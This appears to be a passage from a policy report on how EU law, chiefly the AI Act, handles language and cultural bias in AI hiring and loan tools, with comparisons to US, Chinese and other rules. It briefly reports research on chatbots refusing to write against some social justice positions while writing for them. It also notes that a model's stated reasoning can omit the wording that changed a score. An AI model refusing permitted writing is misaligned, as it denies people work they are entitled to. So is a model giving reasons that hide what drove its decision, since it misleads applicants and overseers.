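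If the provider clearly excludes hiring in all its materials, the chatbot is not high-risk. An employer who still pastes in 300 payroll job applications and asks the chatbot to score them has changed its intended purpose, and may take on all the duties of a provider.

That employer would struggle to meet these requirements. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must normally give a new one documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. But it owes no help if it clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and the employer would then have to look for bias in a model whose training data and internals it can't see.

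When a company builds a hiring tool on another developer's model, the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. This applies even to general-purpose models with an open-source licence.

The rule about how providers present their products is only the Commission's reading of the Act, set out in draft guidelines. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. The guidelines had been due by 2 February (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The Commission had apparently not adopted a final version by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

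### Language in EU equality law

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds that include language, ethnic origin, social origin and membership of a national minority. It doesn't mention dialect, but it introduces its list with "such as", so a court could decide that dialect is covered too.

The Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so a rejected job applicant would usually rely instead on the EU's equality directives, which also cover private employers. The directives prohibit discrimination based on sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not language. The applicant would have to show that a language criterion puts one of these groups at a particular disadvantage. The employer could then defend the criterion as a necessary means to a legitimate aim,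 which would be much easier for a job writing English press releases than for payroll work.

In a 2017 case about a Danish lender, the Court of Justice ruled that ethnic discrimination must disadvantage a particular ethnic group. A hiring tool that marks down all second-language writers, whether they are Polish, Brazilian or Nigerian, may therefore be hard to challenge as ethnic discrimination.

EU law on the free movement of workers offers another route for a legal challenge. Roman Angonese, an Italian citizen, applied for a job at a private bank in Bolzano. The bank required proof that candidates knew both Italian and German, and accepted only a certificate that the local authorities issued in that province and nowhere else. Angonese spoke both languages perfectly but didn't have the certificate. In 2000 the Court of Justice ruled that an employer may require language skills but may not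 insist on a local certificate as the only proof. A hiring tool that recognises good English only when it reads like a native speaker's might be open to a similar objection, though the Court has not decided such a case.

Article 10 of the AI Act is broader than the equality directives. It covers biases likely to lead to discrimination prohibited under EU law, and also those likely to have a negative impact on fundamental rights. Because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language, a provider can't safely ignore language bias. The Act may therefore require a company to look for a bias that a rejected applicant would find hard to challenge in court.

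### What a provider has to examine

Article 10(2)(f) and (g) require the provider to examine its training, validation and test data for such biases and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. For the payroll tool, a good way to do this would be to test it on pairs of applications that differ only in whether the wording is hedged or confident.

The number of applications in the test matters, because the effects can be small. Let *d* be the share of pairs in which the tool invites one version to an interview and rejects the other, and *g* the gap between the two invitation rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the provider needs about

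*n* = 7.8 × *d* / *g*²

pairs. If the decision differs in 14% of pairs and the gap is four percentage points, that is 7.8 × 0.14 / 0.04², or about 680 pairs. With only 100 pairs, the chance of detecting the same gap would be about 19%. The Act doesn't say how many tests a provider must run or how large a gap is acceptable.

A provider could also examine its data and still miss the bias. If it only counted the nationalities in its test applications, for example, it could find a reasonable mix without discovering that the tool lowers the score when someone writes "I believe". Arcuschin and colleagues' search for unstated biases shows that a provider can test far more features than the few it already suspects, but the Act does not prescribe such a search.

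Article 10(4) requires data that take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional setting of the intended use, as far as the purpose requires. A provider that tested its tool only on American résumés would have trouble meeting this duty in Belgium, where people apply for jobs in Dutch, French and German. The data for a tool that scores transcripts of interviews in Munich should probably include speakers of Bavarian. The Act presumes that a system meets this requirement if its data reflect the setting.

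The requirement to account for the setting is the closest the duties come to a rule about culture, but people in the same setting can have different cultures. A provider could collect thousands of applications from Dublin, nearly all by people who grew up in Ireland, and describe its data as Irish. The tool might still work poorly for second-language writers who live there. Article 10(3) offers some protection by requiring data that are sufficiently representative and have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

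It is less clear how these rules apply to a company that only writes instructions for someone else's model. Article 10 covers the data sets used to develop a system, but the company can't inspect pretraining data that the model's developer keeps secret. For systems developed without training a model, only the test data must meet the requirements. A company that considers its product to be such a system would still have to test for bias, but would not be responsible for the web text used to train the model.

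Nobody outside the company has to check the tool before it goes on sale. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessment. National market surveillance authorities can investigate the tool later.

### Testing with and without sensitive data

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, treats language differently from the Charter, because it leaves language out of the special categories of data that get extra protection. According to the notes to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 4a*, these categories cover data about a person's health, genes, sex life or sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, politics, religion or philosophy, and union membership, as well as biometric data that identify someone.

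A provider can therefore test for language bias more freely than for ethnic bias. It still needs a legal basis to record an applicant's first language, as it does for any personal data. The stricter rules may also apply if the language strongly suggests the applicant's ethnic origin, as Romani does and English does not. The table shows how these rules apply to three tests of the payroll tool.

| Question | Data needed | Position under EU law |
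|---|---|---|
| Does hedged or second-language wording lower the score? | Matched pairs of invented applications | No personal data needed |
| Do real applicants with a different first language score lower? | Each applicant's first language | Ordinary personal data, unless the language reveals ethnic origin |
| Does the penalty fall mainly on one ethnic group? | Each applicant's ethnic origin | Special category, so a legal basis such as Article 4a is needed |

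Matched pairs are the best place to start, but they can't show how many real applicants lose out or whether those applicants belong mainly to one group, which could decide a claim of ethnic discrimination.

Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of data for this purpose, as far as it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

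- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
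- The provider's records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

The first condition means that the payroll tool's provider should test the tool with invented applications before it asks anyone about their ethnic origin. Because of the ban on sharing, if the employer collected its applicants' ethnic origin under this article, it apparently could not pass the data to the provider, even though the provider is the one that can change the tool. Because the data must be deleted, the provider could also need new data to test the next version.

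Before the amendment, the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it, under the same conditions, to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The developer of an ordinary chatbot can now use the permission if the bias it is looking for is likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to prohibited discrimination. The article does not require this wider group to look for bias. Article 4a already applies, so that providers can prepare before their duties begin.

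### What the employer and the applicant find out

Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers clear instructions that include the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. An overall accuracy figure can hide poor performance for one group. Suppose the payroll tool agrees with experienced recruiters on 92% of applications by people writing in their first language and on 74% of the others. If one application in ten comes from a second-language writer, the overall figure is 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 74, or about 90%, and an employer who saw only that number would have no reason to worry. However, "where appropriate" leaves the provider some room to decide which groups to report, and the information goes to the employer, not to the applicants.

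Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. The design must also help them stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A recruiter might then notice that the tool gave a 2 to an applicant with an excellent record.

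A small penalty is harder to notice. A recruiter sees one version of each application, so she can't tell that the same facts in confident English would have scored a point higher. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who received moderately biased advice reproduced the bias almost exactly. The Act also doesn't explicitly require reviewers to be able to read the applicant's language, though "competence" might reasonably include this, since someone who can't read Pashto can't check a Pashto translation.

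Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, and what they will do if the harm occurs. This applies to a public agency that uses AI to hire a payroll clerk and to a bank that uses AI to assess loan applicants. It applies to a private company that uses AI to hire a payroll clerk only if the company provides public services.

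The assessment should lead a bank to ask whether many of its loan applicants write in a second language. But the bank relies partly on the provider's instructions to judge the risk to them. If the provider never tested how language affects the system's results, the bank may have nothing to report. On 16 November 2026, the European Commission opened a consultation on a draft questionnaire for these assessments, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, so organisations that represent linguistic minorities could still ask for a question about language.

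The employer must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them. If the decision significantly affects an applicant in a way she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 lets her ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help the payroll clerk challenge her score, but the explanation could be clear and still mislead her if the model's stated reasons leave out the wording that changed the score. The article also gives her no right to see how the tool would have scored the same facts in different words.

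An equality body may be better able than an individual applicant to find out whether a high-risk system discriminates. Under Article 77, authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain the system's documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documents do not show whether someone has broken the law, they can ask that authority to organise a test of the system. The test could compare matched pairs, which an applicant has no practical way to do.

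### The dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed most of these duties. They now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The regulation did not postpone the right to an explanation in the same way, but that right depends on the high-risk classification, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

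Systems that reach the market before the duties apply do not have to meet them unless their design changes significantly. A provider could therefore release a hiring tool in autumn 2027 and sell the same version for years without examining it for language bias. This exemption may matter less for tools based on language models, because providers often replace the underlying model, and a new model would probably count as a significant change. The Commission's draft guidelines give systems intended for public authorities, such as asylum offices, until 2 August 2030 to comply.

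Existing equality law applies in the meantime. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's algorithm for delivering job advertisements discriminated, and France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion that October (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*). Both cases concerned gender, which the equality directives cover. A case about language would be harder, for the reasons above.

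### The standard on bias

The Act sets requirements for providers, and technical standards will specify how to meet them. If a provider's system follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements that the standard covers.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By then only one harmonised standard was available, on how providers should manage quality.

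The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft, and Napolitano reports that it opened for public comment in October 2026. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's page on the project, says the standard covers bias from both data and design choices. This would address one weakness of only counting who appears in a data set. The scope also includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Depending on how the final text uses this phrase, a company that specifies that its tool should reward confident writing might argue that it wanted the hedged payroll application to score lower. But the specification can't override the Act, and a bias that leads to prohibited discrimination remains a problem even if the provider intended it.

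The public can see little of how these standards are developed. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Comments on the draft may also take effect late. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards can skip the formal vote if the comment stage has a positive result, with comments addressed in the next version. If this happens with the bias standard, a request to add language, dialect and writing style to the features that providers must test might not change the first edition. A provider could then follow the standard and be presumed to comply without ever comparing how its system treats the hedged application and the confident one.

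## What is disputed about regulating this bias?

The EU's high-risk rules leave out most of what people use chatbots for, and critics disagree about how far the law should go. Companies and rights groups are also divided over the delay to those rules, and the data protection authorities objected to the Commission's plan to let more companies use sensitive data in bias tests. Governments outside the EU disagree about what bias is, so a chatbot that satisfies China's content rules could fail the US government's demand for ideological neutrality.

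### Slanted answers from ordinary chatbots

Most of the evidence on values and politics comes from general chatbots, whose everyday advice falls outside the high-risk duties. In *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the legal scholar Adrian Kuenzler and the computer scientist Stefan Schmid argue that EU law is not equipped to deal with slanted answers from these chatbots. They define communication bias as the systematic favouring of certain social, cultural or political perspectives in what a model writes, which can affect users' beliefs and eventually public debate. An answer can have this bias without any false statements, for instance if it describes a policy's drawbacks at length and its benefits in one line.

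The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks to society and reduce them. Kuenzler and Schmid object that documentation doesn't make an answer less slanted. Most of the checks also take place before release, and afterwards the Act relies largely on the provider to monitor its own product.

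The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, deals with content that is already online. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, public debate and elections. These duties cover a chatbot built into a large social network. But in 2025 Kuenzler and Schmid expected most stand-alone chatbots to fall outside them, because they typically don't spread information to the public as platforms do.

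The law has since changed slightly. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the Commission will supervise AI systems that themselves qualify as very large platforms or search engines under the AI Act, starting from their DSA risk assessments. Providers of the largest chatbots could therefore have to examine how their systems describe politicians in different languages. Career advice to a newly married woman fits less easily under "public debate" or "elections", and smaller chatbots remain outside this arrangement.

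Kuenzler and Schmid want more competition, so that a few companies don't set the tone of public debate. They propose bringing language models under the Digital Markets Act, which prohibits dominant companies from favouring their own services and sometimes requires them to share data with rivals. But more companies may not mean more viewpoints. The 11 models that Amayuelas and colleagues tested shifted in similar ways from one language to another, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues found much less variety in the answers of 21 leading models than in people's preferences. Competing developers draw on similar web text and probably aim at the same large markets, so a Khmer speaker would gain little from another model trained mostly on English.

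They also want users to have a say in how developers collect data, train models and evaluate the results. This could help someone who wants advice that takes religious duty seriously. But the paper warns that tailoring answers to a user's preferences can create echo chambers, so individual control could make some slanted answers worse. Giving users a joint say over the default might avoid this, but the paper doesn't explain how millions of people would decide together.

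The most practical of their proposals is outside audits. Approved researchers would get access to the models, and authorities could act on users' complaints and order changes to a product. Auditors could use tests such as GermanPartiesQA, which compares models' answers with the positions of German political parties. Auditors could also check whether a model changes its answers to agree with the user.

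### Who decides what a neutral answer is?

An authority that orders a company to correct a slanted answer has to decide what a balanced one would look like. Many people would not trust any government with that decision.

Kuenzler and Schmid share much of this worry. They note that authorities have used public safety and health to justify restrictions on speech, and that the Commission, a political body, oversees much of the enforcement in the EU. Officials could press companies to promote a particular agenda. Safeguards can also introduce their own slant. They cite research on AI systems that refused to write against certain social justice positions but readily wrote in favour of them. These risks are partly why Kuenzler and Schmid emphasise competition and user control so strongly.

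The objection is strongest against rules that prescribe content. An official has no better claim to neutrality than a developer in California on whether a woman should defy her parents over a marriage. The objection is much weaker against a rule that makes companies measure differences and publish them. A company could report how favourably its chatbot describes the same leaders in 20 languages and leave readers to judge the result. Someone would still have to choose the questions, and Khan and colleagues showed how much the answer format can affect results. But other researchers can repeat a published test and dispute its design.

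### The delay to the high-risk duties

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, arguing that the technical standards and guidance companies needed were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) warned that this lateness would raise costs and slow innovation, and estimated that the whole package of changes would save between €297 million and €433 million. *AI omnibus* (2026), by DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, calls the delay "a necessary pause" because companies can't realistically comply without standards, guidance and working authorities.

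People disagree about whether the rules burden business. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, cites Karin Väyrynen and colleagues, who think the Act could give companies the legal clarity to innovate with more confidence.

Before the proposal was published, 127 organisations signed Amnesty International's *Joint statement* against the planned changes to EU digital law. The most detailed reply on the delay came in March 2026 from Equinet and ENNHRI, networks that represent more than 60 equality bodies and human rights institutions. Their statement accompanies the College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026), a submission to the Dutch Senate. The networks point out that the standards are voluntary, so companies can obey the law without them, and that the Commission could have issued its own technical specifications.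 They accept that enforcement may be weaker if authorities aren't ready in time, but argue that this doesn't justify postponing the duties and that the delay puts companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage.

Nine rights groups also object in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the later date gives companies more time to release products under the exemption for systems already on the market. Outsiders may also have trouble identifying these products. Henning (2026) reports in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the EU's public register of high-risk systems won't open until the second half of 2027.

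Europe's data protection authorities took a middle position in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). The EDPB brings together the national authorities, and the EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions. They accepted that some of the reasons for the delay were partly objective, but asked whether some duties, such as those on transparency, could start on time. They also questioned the Commission's plan to start the duties 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that enough support was available. Lawmakers replaced this plan with fixed dates but postponed the main high-risk duties together.

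For language bias, missing standards are a better reason to delay approval than to delay testing. A provider can already test its system on matched pairs of applications, as researchers have done for hiring and loans, but it can't yet know how large a gap the authorities will tolerate. Lawmakers could have required providers to test and report their results from August 2026, and set the limits later.

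The extra 16 months matter most for tools that many employers use. If a hiring tool handles 1,000 applications a month from second-language writers, and its bias lowers their chance of an interview by four percentage points, 40 fewer of them get an interview each month, or 640 over the delay. Keeping the original date would not have protected all of them, because systems already on the market would still have been exempt.

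### Sensitive data for bias tests

The dispute over sensitive data is narrower, because the Commission, the data protection authorities and the equality bodies all accept that some bias tests need such data. One example is a test of whether a hiring tool's language penalty falls mainly on Roma applicants.

They disagreed about how easily companies should be able to use this data. The EDPB and EDPS supported a wider permission in principle. They reasoned that an undetected bias may harm many more people than the test would, and that no list of high-risk systems can cover every harmful one. But EU law normally prohibits processing such data, so they wanted any exception to be narrow. The table compares their requests with the Commission's proposal and the final text.

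| Question | Commission, November 2025 | Data protection authorities, January 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When may companies outside the high-risk rules use the data? | To detect and correct bias | Only if the harm from the bias could be serious enough | If the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to prohibited discrimination |
| How necessary must the data be? | "Necessary" for high-risk providers, "necessary and proportionate" for others | "Strictly necessary" for everyone | "Strictly necessary" for everyone |
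| Which lower-risk systems might need it? | No examples | Add examples | Tools that assess applications for public permits or licences |
| Must those companies look for bias? | Unclear | Say so clearly if they must | No |

The authorities therefore got most of what they asked for. The word "strictly" could decide a case. A company might be able to detect a language penalty with invented applications, but do it faster with data on real applicants' ethnic origin. If the law said only "necessary", the company might have argued that the real data met that test, but it could hardly argue that they were strictly necessary.

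EDRi and its partners still object because they fear that companies will come to treat sensitive data as a normal part of AI development, and that regulators will struggle to notice misuse in systems subject to few other rules. They also doubt that replacing names with codes protects people, because AI tools can often work out who someone is from the remaining details. This risk is greatest for small language communities. Only about 2,000 people speak Saterfrisian, for example, so a record of someone's first language, age and occupation might be enough to identify them.

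Equinet and ENNHRI distinguish between collecting sensitive data to audit a system and collecting it to build one. They accept that both may be legitimate, but want a company to show that it needs the data to meet a specific duty against discrimination. But the final text also lets companies with no such duty use the data, and the new article doesn't require companies to publish what they find.

### What other governments count as bias

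The EU's high-risk rules mainly concern people whom a system puts at a disadvantage, while the US federal government has focused on the opinions that developers build into models. In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that should not influence answers. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order covers government purchases, not the chatbots that companies sell to the public.

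The word "intentionally" limits what the rule covers. If a model gives more favorable answers about China's leaders in Chinese because of the web text it was trained on, nobody intended that slant, so only the demand for truthfulness might apply. Searching for only one kind of bias can also mislead. Törnberg's experiments found a small advantage for Black names and a penalty for African American English, so a search for only overcorrection could miss the penalty, and a search for only traditional discrimination could miss the advantage.

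Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, is unusually explicit about language. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination includes unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of their limited proficiency in English. The payroll applicant could cite this wording, whereas in the EU she would probably have to argue that the tool disadvantaged an ethnic group. The law also provided for an explanation of the main reasons for an unfavourable decision and a chance to appeal. Colorado postponed the law to June 2026 under pressure to rewrite it, so the 2024 wording may not be the rule in force today.

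In another order in December 2025, Trump criticised the Colorado law on the grounds that it might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects. The criticism has some merit for a job such as court interpreting but little for payroll work, where a tool that ignored hedged phrasing would probably judge applicants more accurately.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts more emphasis on explanation. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, which includes some systems for hiring and loans, must be able to explain a result and the main criteria behind it, and give an overview of the training data, as far as technically feasible. A company might offer the model's written reasoning as its explanation, but in Li Wei's case that reasoning did not mention the grammatical errors.

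China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services require providers to prevent discrimination based on characteristics such as ethnicity, belief, region and sex, but also require content to uphold "core socialist values". An answer that Waight and colleagues would count as slanted towards the Chinese government might therefore comply with these rules.

India has focused more on whether models work well in its many languages. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, leading developers made voluntary commitments that included better multilingual evaluation. This focus on performance largely avoids the argument about neutrality, because hardly anyone objects to making models more accurate in Tamil. But a model could pass accuracy tests and still give Tamil speakers advice based on someone else's values.

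Kuenzler and Schmid expect EU law to influence rules elsewhere because companies won't want to lose access to such a large market. Such influence seems less likely for political and cultural content than for technical documentation. A company can use the same test report in several countries, but it may need different versions of a chatbot if one government requires a viewpoint that another rejects.

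### Where the research appears in the debate

The EU documents in these disputes make little use of studies of linguistic or cultural bias. The European Commission consulted companies and other interested parties on its proposal and received 513 responses to its main call for evidence. Otherwise, it relied mainly on internal analysis. It carried out no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. Equinet and ENNHRI disagree, arguing that several of the changes could seriously affect people's rights. An assessment could have included an estimate of how many job or loan applicants the delay might harm.

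The data protection authorities complained that neither the proposal nor the analysis published with it gave examples of bias that would justify wider use of sensitive data. Their opinion cites laws, earlier opinions and a report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, but no study of bias against a language, dialect or culture. Lawmakers then added an example about permits and licences, which doesn't mention language either.

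The research on bias that Kuenzler and Schmid cite is mostly about politics. Much of what they say about models' leanings, including that most models appear liberal and centred on the United States, rests on a single paper, which Schmid co-wrote and which introduced GermanPartiesQA. They cite no study focused on dialects or low-resource languages. Trump's July 2025 order relied on examples, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, rather than on systematic studies.

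Bias research reaches policymakers by other routes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written partly for governments, cites the gap between models' knowledge of everyday life in the United States and in Ethiopia. Legal texts rarely cite studies, so the lack of citations doesn't prove that lawmakers ignored the evidence. But an official who read only the documents on the delay and on sensitive data would have little reason to ask whether a hiring tool penalises second-language writers.

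Studies would be easier to use in these debates if researchers tested the hiring tools that European employers use, ran them on job applications in several EU languages, and reported results separately for the groups that equality law protects.
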